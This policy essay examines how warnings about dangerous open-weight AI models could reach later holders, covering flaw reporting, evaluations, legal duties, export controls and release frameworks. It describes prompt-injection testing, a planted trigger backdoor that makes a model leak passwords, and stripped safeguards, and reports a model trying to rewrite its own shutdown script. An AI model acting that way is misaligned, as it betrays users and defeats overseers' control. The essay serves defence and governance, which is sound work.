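An advisory system needs people to report what they find, but they often don't know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, nine allowed public disclosure, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers' forms covered only their own products, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. In 2025, Longpre and other co-authors had argued that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible across organisations.

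In response, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built an online form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A person who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities instead of the rest of the form, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. Anyone reporting the problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have needed this guidance, but only one of the 12 existing systems gave any.

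For other flaws, the system produces a report in a standard format that computers can read. The reporter can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the system selects relevant recipients. The security company Mindgard, which got no reply from Moonshot about Kimi 2.6, could have used FLARE-AI to send the same report to several other organisations at once.

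The definition of a flaw is broad enough for most hazards in open-weight models, since it covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one. But FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, so it isn't a public register. Using it is voluntary, and its recipients don't include deployers such as hospital D. Longpre and colleagues also leave flaws that spread between models through fine-tuning to future work.

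Hugging Face, which helped develop FLARE-AI, may be the most useful recipient. If it displayed confirmed reports on a model's page, and on the pages of derivatives that name the model as their source, new downloaders would see them without searching a register.

### Outside evaluations as notices

Government institutes already publish something close to hazard advisories. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without reporting any results for cyber capability or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, gave results for both. CAISI concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on browser software.

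The assessment also covers a risk that matters to hospital D, whose model reads letters from outsiders. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether GLM-5.2 would follow them. None of the publicly known attacks worked. When an automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. A hospital could use these results to decide whether to let the model open other programs while it reads patients' letters.

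Like a good software advisory, the assessment identifies the version tested. CAISI used a compressed version of the weights, because that seemed to be what Z.ai ran for customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression hadn't made the model much worse. It didn't test copies with the safeguards removed, so its refusal results show only the minimum help a determined misuser could get.

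Results from another evaluator, the non-profit SaferAI, appear to conflict with CAISI's. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks, while CAISI found that the model refused most of a set of 30 malicious cyber requests. This is probably because CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose openly, while its attack-building tasks, which the model never refused, did not. A deployer who read only about the 30 requests would have too much confidence in the safeguards.

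A model's score on the same test can differ between reports. CAISI's July report put GLM-5.2's score on a test called ExploitBench at 21.4%, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later put it at 24%. A register should list such results side by side, with the conditions of each test, so that readers don't mistake a difference in method for a change in the model.

None of these evaluations has a defined recipient. UK AISI and CAISI didn't ask anyone to act on their findings about Kimi K3. They updated the web page on 12 August, but people who had read the earlier version had no reason to return to it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published the weights after the assessment.

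AISI aims its work on open-weight models at the people who defend computer networks, and points them to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on strengthening their basic security. This is useful to a hospital that might be attacked, but it doesn't help the hospital find out what its own model can do.

### Cost, foreign developers and attackers

Testing is probably cheaper than it sounds once someone has built the test. AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated company network cost about $46 at advertised prices, so ten runs would cost under $500. Ten runs on each of the more than two million public models on Hugging Face would cost over $900 million, and most of those models are far too weak to attempt the task. Those running a register could instead test the leading models, presume that their derivatives have the same capabilities, and retest a derivative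 only if many people use it or someone reports a change. The main expense would be expert staff, whom McKernon and colleagues want governments to employ directly so that officials develop their own understanding of AI.

Foreign developers are a more serious problem for a registry than for advisories. Moonshot may have little interest in describing its training data to the US government. If it refused to register Kimi K3, American hospitals and companies would have to stop using the model or break the rule against using unregistered models. Countries could recognise each other's registrations, as McKernon and colleagues suggest, but their governments would first have to agree to do so. An evaluator can write an advisory about an open-weight model without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers.

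A public list of dangerous capabilities could also help criminals choose a model. Longpre and colleagues raise a related concern that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But developers and evaluators already publish models' scores on tests of cyber capability, and criminals can compare them. A hospital using one of these models is less likely to know about the scores. A sensible compromise would be to publish the capability, the test conditions and the precautions, but keep working attacks and methods for bypassing safeguards confidential.

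Some readers will want the capability for good reasons. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. An advisory leaves defenders free to use the model, so it doesn't require anyone to settle that argument.

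### Getting deployers to look

The register would list models but not who has them, so nobody would know to write to hospital D. D would have to search the register, but it knows the model only by the name that hobbyist C gave the file. Whether D could search by the weights instead is a technical question. A deployer that knows which model it has could subscribe to updates, as companies do for software.

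D also needs a reason to search. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring organisations to check that any model large or dangerous enough to need registration is in the registry, and fining those that don't. They would give organisations 6 to 12 months to learn about the rule before it took effect, and would focus on business customers because prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste resources. But an organisation could comply just by confirming that the model's name was in the registry. For the check to serve as a warning, a legislature would have to give deployers access to the hazard entries and require them to read them.

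A government could start by requiring its own agencies to check the register. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In November 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw on the list by a set date. Private companies can read the list, but the order doesn't bind them. A similar order for AI models could require a public hospital to search the register before installing a model and to follow any precautions listed there. A private hospital would have to do so only if another law required it.

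## The case for legal duties on those who modify, host and deploy models

A legislature that can order a public hospital to search a register can also put duties on everyone else who handles a model. A statute binds even a hobbyist or hospital that never saw or accepted a licence, as long as the courts have jurisdiction over them. Supporters want each duty to fall on whoever controls the model at the relevant stage. The original developer decides what to test before publishing the weights. A firm that fine-tunes the model decides what to train it on, the host decides what appears on the download page, and the deployer decides which programs and networks the model can access.

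### Which developers to regulate

AI laws have so far put most of their duties on original developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what to do about people who modify a model afterwards. This group includes anyone who fine-tunes a model or builds software around it that changes how it works. Hospital D would be included if it connected its letter-summarising model to other programs, but not if it ran the model unchanged.

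Besides weakening safeguards, modifiers can make a model more capable. According to research that Williams and colleagues cite, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Williams and colleagues found verified cases of actual harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage.

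A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, update the model card, test the new model, repair its safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against software firm B itself if B's medical version was dangerous. But there are many modifiers, and compliance costs burden small ones most. Some would stop modifying models and others would ignore the rules. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes affected it. This objection is partly an argument for hazard notices, because B has little reason to test a medical model for network attacks if developer A never mentioned that risk.

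The government could instead make A responsible for what others might do to its model. A would have to test how dangerous a modified version could become, leave a margin of safety, and tell later developers which changes to avoid. Several other duties on the list, such as monitoring what customers fine-tune and cutting off those who misbehave, make sense only for a closed model. Williams and colleagues accept that many of these duties would be impractical for open ones. They also point out that a company banned from training on certain data could get around the ban by having a subsidiary do it.

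A government could also rely on existing tort law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others, instead of passing new rules. The government might add voluntary guidance, which courts could use to decide what counts as reasonable care. Tort law can deal with dangers that legislators didn't foresee. But it applies only after someone has been harmed, and that person would have to prove what went wrong inside companies whose records they can't see.

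Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, duties on original developers wherever a government regulates them, and a narrow rule for modifiers if modified models cause enough harm. The narrow rule would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have some other reason to believe the result could be unacceptably dangerous. They would have to register and show either that they hadn't raised the risk to that level or that they had dealt with it.

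An explicit warning from the original developer could give a modifier "reason to believe". Suppose B weakened the safeguards by accident while training on medical text. Without a warning, B would probably have no duties, because it didn't weaken them knowingly. If A had stated in its card that fine-tuning could make the model unacceptably dangerous, B would probably have to register and test.

This gives both companies an incentive to behave badly. B might be better off not reading the model card. A legislature could prevent that by treating B as knowing about any warning on the page it downloaded the model from ("constructive notice"). A might warn against every conceivable modification to shift the blame, and the one warning that mattered would be hard to find. Requiring A to tie each warning to a test result would help.

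### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can already be treated as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Suppose B had started from gpt-oss-120b, which took roughly 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. A third of that is about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The usual estimate for training is six operations for each token and each weight in use, and gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion weights at a time. If B trained it on a billion tokens of medical text, a large collection for a small firm, the sum would be:

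6 × (5.1 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

B would be about 80,000 times below the threshold and would need more than 80 trillion tokens to reach it. The figure for the original training assumes that OpenAI's chips ran at top speed, which they can't have done, but even at a third of that speed B would be more than 25,000 times below the threshold.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and B would still fall short of it by a factor of about 1,000.

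A firm that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes, and could still use the exemption for free and open-source models. The EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects very few modifiers to cross the threshold, according to Williams and colleagues. Small firms will welcome that, but a modifier can badly damage a model's safeguards without coming near the threshold, for example by merging two models, which takes almost no computing. The proposed registry's margins for new versions have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues also suggest a high computing threshold, perhaps a tenth of the figure that brings an original model under regulation, but only as one of several possible signs of danger.

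### Failure to warn in American law

An American court can hold a seller liable for harm that a reasonable warning would have prevented. The standard summary of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to.

Whether a model is a product is unsettled. The Restatement's definition centres on tangible goods, and courts have disagreed about software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead, but that case involved a finished app run by a company. A bare file of weights is further from anything courts have treated as a product. Giving the file away wouldn't protect A, because the rules cover businesses that distribute products as well as those that sell them.

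If the rules do apply, A should warn about dangers it knew of or could reasonably have discovered before release. Section 10 of the Restatement covers dangers that emerge afterwards. A business has to warn people after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The business knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk.
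- It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble.

After Epoch AI published its finding about GLM-5.3 and browser attacks, Z.ai almost certainly knew of the risk and could easily have added a line to the model's page. But Z.ai has no list of the people who downloaded the weights in August. Under the Restatement's commentary, a seller without customer records may have no duty to warn after the sale. A developer that never asks who is downloading its model is therefore in a safer legal position than one that keeps a mailing list. A legislature could remove this advantage by requiring every commercial developer to post later findings on the model's original page and to notify anyone whose contact details it has.

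Two other rules would move responsibility away from A. Under the component rule, a company that supplies a sound part isn't liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial role in fitting the part. A could argue that its model was a sound part and that B chose to make a medical product from it. That argument would be weaker if A had concealed what the model could do.

The sophisticated-user rule relieves a supplier of the duty to warn people about dangers already known in their trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a technician sued over a toxic gas that formed when he heated refrigerant in an air conditioner. California's Supreme Court held that the maker didn't have to warn trained technicians, since they could be expected to know of the danger. AI developers can likewise be expected to know that fine-tuning may damage safeguards, so A might not have to tell B.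 But B couldn't know what only A's tests had revealed. Hospital D isn't an AI developer, so it would have a good argument that it couldn't be expected to know about either the fine-tuning risk or A's test results.

Even if A gave no warning, it might escape liability for a cyberattack by arguing that the criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but less readily when the crime was the danger A should have warned about.

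### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the manufacturer presented it, including any instructions, so a missing warning can count as a defect.

The directive covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the older national rules. Those rules also still govern products already on the market by that date, which would include Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in their original form. A derivative first supplied in 2027 could count as a new product.

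The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software whose supplier isn't acting commercially, so Hobbyist C isn't liable under it. It is less clear whether a company such as Moonshot acts commercially when it gives away weights and sells access to the same model. If a manufacturer builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for defects in that software.

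Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer, which is a much more natural test for B than the AI Act's computing threshold. A modification can be substantial if it increases the risk in a way the original maker didn't plan for. B would have a defence if the defect was in a part it hadn't affected. That defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and an old engine, but fine-tuning can change numbers throughout a model's file. B would therefore need tests of both models to show that the original could already attack a network.

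Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A patient hurt because an attack disrupted their treatment might have a case, but D couldn't recover the cost of rebuilding its network. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This partly answers the objection that claimants can't see what happens inside AI companies.

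| | Williams and colleagues' proposed rule | EU computing threshold | US failure to warn | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original developer | Duties as the original developer, if regulated | Already the provider | Possible for dangers known at release, doubtful for later ones | Possible, if the release was commercial |
| B, fine-tuned the model | Duties if B knew of the risk or A had warned it | Far below it | Possible for what B knew or should have known | Likely if B acts commercially and its change was substantial |
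| C, compressed it and dropped the card | Probably none | Below it | Unlikely, because C isn't in business | Exempt |
| D, installed C's file | None, unless D adds software that makes it riskier | Doesn't apply | None as a seller, but D must take reasonable care of its patients | None as a user |

C did not pass on the notice, and none of these rules is likely to reach C. A law could make it an offence to remove a hazard notice, but a regulator would struggle to find and pursue thousands of hobbyists. However, C needed a host for the file, and there are far fewer hosts than hobbyists.

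### What hosts could do

The law could require a host to show the original model's warning on the page of every derivative. Hugging Face already has most of the features this would need. Uploaders can state which model they started from, and the site uses their answers to display a family tree. But C can leave the answer blank. A host could require an answer, allow "unknown", and display that prominently. D would then at least see that nobody had stated the file's origin, and could hardly claim it had no reason to ask.

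Hosts could also make people acknowledge a warning before downloading. Hugging Face lets a model's publisher require visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept terms. The publisher decides whether to use this feature, so Meta can, but C won't. The program Ollama downloads models from its library with a single command and no acknowledgement. A compulsory step would annoy people who download models automatically, and many people would click through without reading. The contact details may be more useful than the warning, because a host could use them to tell everyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 about a new finding. The host would also have a list of who has which model, so a law would need to limit other uses of that list.

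The most drastic duty is to delist a model. Hosts already do this under their own rules or outside pressure. In May 2025 Civitai, a host for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, partly because payment companies objected. Hugging Face still lists "abliterated" models. Deleting a model's page also removes the place for a warning, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a host could remove the file and keep the page. Software hosts have a milder option. On npm, which distributes JavaScript code, an author can mark a package as deprecated, and anyone who installs it sees the author's message.

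European law already makes some duties of hosts depend on notice. Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content until it knows about it, and it must then act quickly. But a model isn't illegal merely because it can attack a network. By contrast, Williams and colleagues note that Britain's Crime and Policing Bill would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce abuse material. A duty to display warnings would avoid the question of legality, since the host would only have to pass on what a developer or a recognised evaluator had found.

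The American debate in 2026 has focused more on where models come from. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, according to Lawfare, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. A rule based on nationality would do little to help D, which needs to know what its file can do and may not know which country it came from.

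### What deployers could do

D has the most control over what its model can reach but the least information. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations like D. Like OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the guidance warns these organisations that they may have to supply their own protections, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

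Under the guidance, deployers should establish where a file came from before testing how it behaves. They should look for a cryptographic signature, which shows that the file is the one its publisher released, and record an open risk if there is none. Testing can't replace this step. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a trigger in a small Qwen model. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it revealed the project's passwords. A deployer who didn't know the trigger would have had little chance of finding it through testing.

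Deployers should then keep watching for new variants, changes at the host, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Because updated weights may not be released until long after a threat appears, the guidance also recommends controls that a deployer can change quickly, such as input and output filters, access limits and human oversight. D could have done most of this without knowing anything about A. It would have recorded C's unsigned file as a risk and might have kept the file away from the rest of the network.

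A court could consider the guidance when deciding whether D took reasonable care, even though it isn't law. European hospitals also have a firmer obligation: the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires them to secure patient data in proportion to the risk, including any risk that a published warning describes.

A legislature that wanted to go further could require organisations such as hospitals and power companies to record the origin of any model they connect to their networks, check for warnings at installation and at fixed intervals, and limit the model's access if they can't trace it. D could easily have done this. The rule could exempt anyone who runs a model on a laptop for their own use.

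TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, similarly calls for separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. It lists two weaknesses of open models: people can remove or weaken their safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. The law firm Haynes Boone described the first version, from 2024, as non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about open models in a 2025 Chinese standards roadmap.

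Some Chinese proposals deal directly with notice. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggests that industry bodies send incident reports to the organisations that use AI. This would help the reports reach D, which has no contact with A but probably belongs to a hospital association. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, says that China still lacks routine expert testing for hidden backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safeguards. In a commentary reprinted in HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, a Chinese state media account calls for systems for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting serious incidents and governing derivatives after a model's release, but it does not say who would be responsible for them.

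### Export controls after publication

Governments can also try to control who receives a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

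The order took effect within hours because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A similar letter could not have had the same effect on GLM-5.3. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, these could include cloud companies that rent out the chips and companies that sell online access to the models. Small models have no obvious chokepoint once people have downloaded them.

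An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. It also objects that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Controls also need enforcement, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the Biden administration's earlier controls on exporting models.

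China has considered its own export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets an October 2026 proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop open models from leaving the country, though it isn't doing so now. Such a rule could keep a future Kimi model from foreign hospitals. It would not help hospitals that already have Kimi K3, and even a perfectly enforced export control gives holders no information about what the model can do.

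### Small developers, private copies and other countries

Duties on modifiers could do damage if legislators write them with large companies in mind. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, objects that AI proposals too often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens next, when open-source projects rarely work that way. He also reports that open-source developers in California persuaded lawmakers to fix such mismatches without giving up the safety goals, although taking part required legal and technical expertise that many projects lack.

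Exempting open models altogether would be too lenient. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on them but argues that their ordinary use poses foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce. The burden depends on the duty. A full safety assessment could cost a hobbyist more than the project is worth, while naming the original model and keeping its warning takes a few minutes. A sensible law would require C only to name the model and keep the warning, and would require testing only from firms like B and people who deliberately remove safeguards.

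In the United States, such duties could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises including speech protections in any licensing system regardless. A duty to display a warning is easier to defend than a duty to get permission before publishing, because courts have often let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. It would be harder to defend if the developer disputed the warning's accuracy.

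Regulation can partly reach foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a country can regulate hosts and deployers on its own territory even if it can't regulate the developer. Stricter rules in one country may still change where people get their models. According to another article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models. A duty to pass on warnings is much less likely to have that effect, since everyone could still publish models.

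Legal duties are hardest to enforce on private copies, because nobody else sees a model that a holder alters and never uploads. After an attack, a court may be able to punish the holder if investigators can find them. Before an attack, the law depends on holders who are willing to obey it, which probably includes B and D but not someone who wants the dangerous capability.

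## The case for deciding before release instead of warning afterwards

A warning changes the behaviour only of people who want to avoid harm, and once the weights are published, nobody can take them back from the rest. Some developers and researchers conclude that a developer should decide what to do about a sufficiently dangerous capability before publishing the weights. The developer can withhold the weights, delay their release, limit who receives them, or try to remove the capability first.

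A developer that waits can still publish a closed model's weights later, as Tse and colleagues point out, but people who would have used the model well go without it in the meantime. Transformer thought DeepSeek's v3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous. It still wanted the company to test before release, because some later model will be dangerous and will stay in circulation after it is withdrawn, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

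### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones before release:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards or trains the model for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosts take precautions | Releases in stages, admits only vetted or approved users, or offers the model online while it evaluates a release of the weights |
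| Red | Crosses a red line, for example on biological or cyber attacks | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates again |

A model that is acceptable as a closed service can be too dangerous to release as a download. A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor use and ban accounts, which removes some of the risk and lets it offer a more capable model. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own. A skilled team can also strip the safeguards and upload the result for novices to run. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. OpenAI tried to measure this in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

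A given capability does less damage when society has good defences, such as hospitals that repair their software quickly and DNA suppliers that screen their orders. A model that belongs in the red zone this year might therefore not belong there in two years. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all these factors together instead of setting a separate test for each. That is sensible, but two careful evaluators could then put the same model in different zones, and the company that wants to release the model usually has the final say.

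If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the framework offers only "ecosystem-level responses". Hosts could restrict downloads or check who is requesting them, researchers could monitor public derivatives, and developers could share early warnings. Supporters of deciding before release therefore still need hazard notices for models they misjudged and for models already in circulation. They also want documentation for models in the green zone.

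### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for Z.ai, cite the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

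Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but the company writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

A delay can do some good even if the weights come out unchanged, because software makers can repair security flaws before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 such flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But a two-week delay leaves very little time to write a repair and get it onto everyone's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic took a more permanent approach by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at building attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

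The delay also did little for later holders. The model card presents the cyber scores as achievements. It gives no results from the safety evaluations that justified the wait and no warning about misuse, though Tse and colleagues recommend publishing evaluation data alongside the weights. Epoch AI's later finding about browser attacks would have had to reach many people. The model's page on Hugging Face shows 410,074 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions.

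### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own release policy. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but a model that it approves for its online service now needs a separate approval before the weights can go out, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each of these, DeepSeek places the model at one of three levels, as described by 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*:

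- L1: less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessments.
- L2: at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model but behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek must compare the model with its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3: at least as capable as the best closed models. DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

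At L2 the company must also consider releasing in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service, since those don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, which is closer to what people get when they download the weights.

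The level assigned to a model can depend on which test is used. Suppose DeepSeek had applied the levels to GLM-5.3's cyber capability. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5%, above the 83.8% of the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison, which points to L3. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, above Kimi K3's 32.2% but well below the best closed score of 78.0%, which points to L2. A company that wanted to publish could give more weight to the second test.

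L1 compares a model with whatever is already public, so one reckless release by a competitor lowers the bar for everyone who follows. The comparison also gives no guidance to the developer who releases first. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's similar reasoning about gpt-oss a "moving target", and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

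Outsiders also can't check the safety margin at L3, because DeepSeek only has to document it internally. The company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the same article, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek's policy is a clear improvement on that record if the company follows it. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

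### Leaving the decision to governments

A government could make the decision instead. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe several Chinese proposals. The legal scholar Chen Bing suggests a filing process for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release of technology that bears on national security. Huang Li wants a negative list that would ban publishing any weights that people could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The rule on vulnerabilities, if read literally, would cover nearly every strong coding model. None of these proposals is law yet, though the Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

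In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should require reviews before release and ban models that fail. One of two objections he considers is that reviews are pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, which is true but doesn't show that the review would measure the right thing. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed.

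The other objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy replies that US law can reach the hosts and cloud companies that most people depend on. A ban would push a dangerous model into underground markets that ordinary businesses wouldn't use, which would protect D from installing it by accident. It would do less against criminals, who already use those markets. MacCarthy also accepts that dealing with foreign hosts and developers would require international cooperation.

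Foreign competition also affects whether one company's restraint achieves anything. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* describes two possibilities. Open models may keep improving until American caution is useless, or China may become reluctant to release models once they are truly dangerous. The GLM-5.3 delay and DeepSeek's policy are early evidence for the second, although neither company has announced that it will permanently withhold a particular model.

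### Does a warning help attackers choose a model?

Some people object to public hazard notices because a notice that tells a hospital what to guard against also tells an attacker what to download. Philosophers call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information. The objection depends on several assumptions:

- Attackers can get the model and run it.
- They don't already know what it can do, and wouldn't soon find out without the notice.
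- Knowing leads them to pick a more dangerous model than they otherwise would.
- The extra harm they do outweighs the harm that careful holders prevent.

For cyber capabilities, the assumption about what attackers know looks wrong. Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and almost two weeks before CAISI published its assessment, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help them. The hackers could also have read two security companies' reviews praising the model. An attacker can easily test a model's hacking ability by pointing it at a practice target and seeing whether it gets in.

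Attackers don't need a notice to find models without safeguards either, because the people who make them label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss alone, even though OpenAI had delayed its release for extra safety testing. There is much less evidence about what people do with these models. Download counts don't show whether a user is a criminal or a novelist whose requests other models refused. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious AI tools from each other could now build their own from GLM-5.2, for example to write phishing emails. Another security consultant said in June that much of the AI-written attack code seen until then wasn't very good and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale, though models have improved since.

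The objection is much stronger for biological weapons. A novice can't tell whether a model's laboratory advice is correct without trying it, which takes time, equipment and materials. Developers don't promote their models as good at this, so a public ranking could save an attacker the hardest part of the search for a useful model. The reply that attackers can run their own tests mostly fails in this case.

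How much a notice helps an attacker also depends on what it contains and who receives it:

| Disclosure | Contents | Recipients | Value to hospital D | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Test tasks, working attacks and ways around the safeguards | Everyone | Little more than a summary | High |
| Summary | The capability, its severity, the test conditions and precautions | Everyone | High | Some help in choosing a model |
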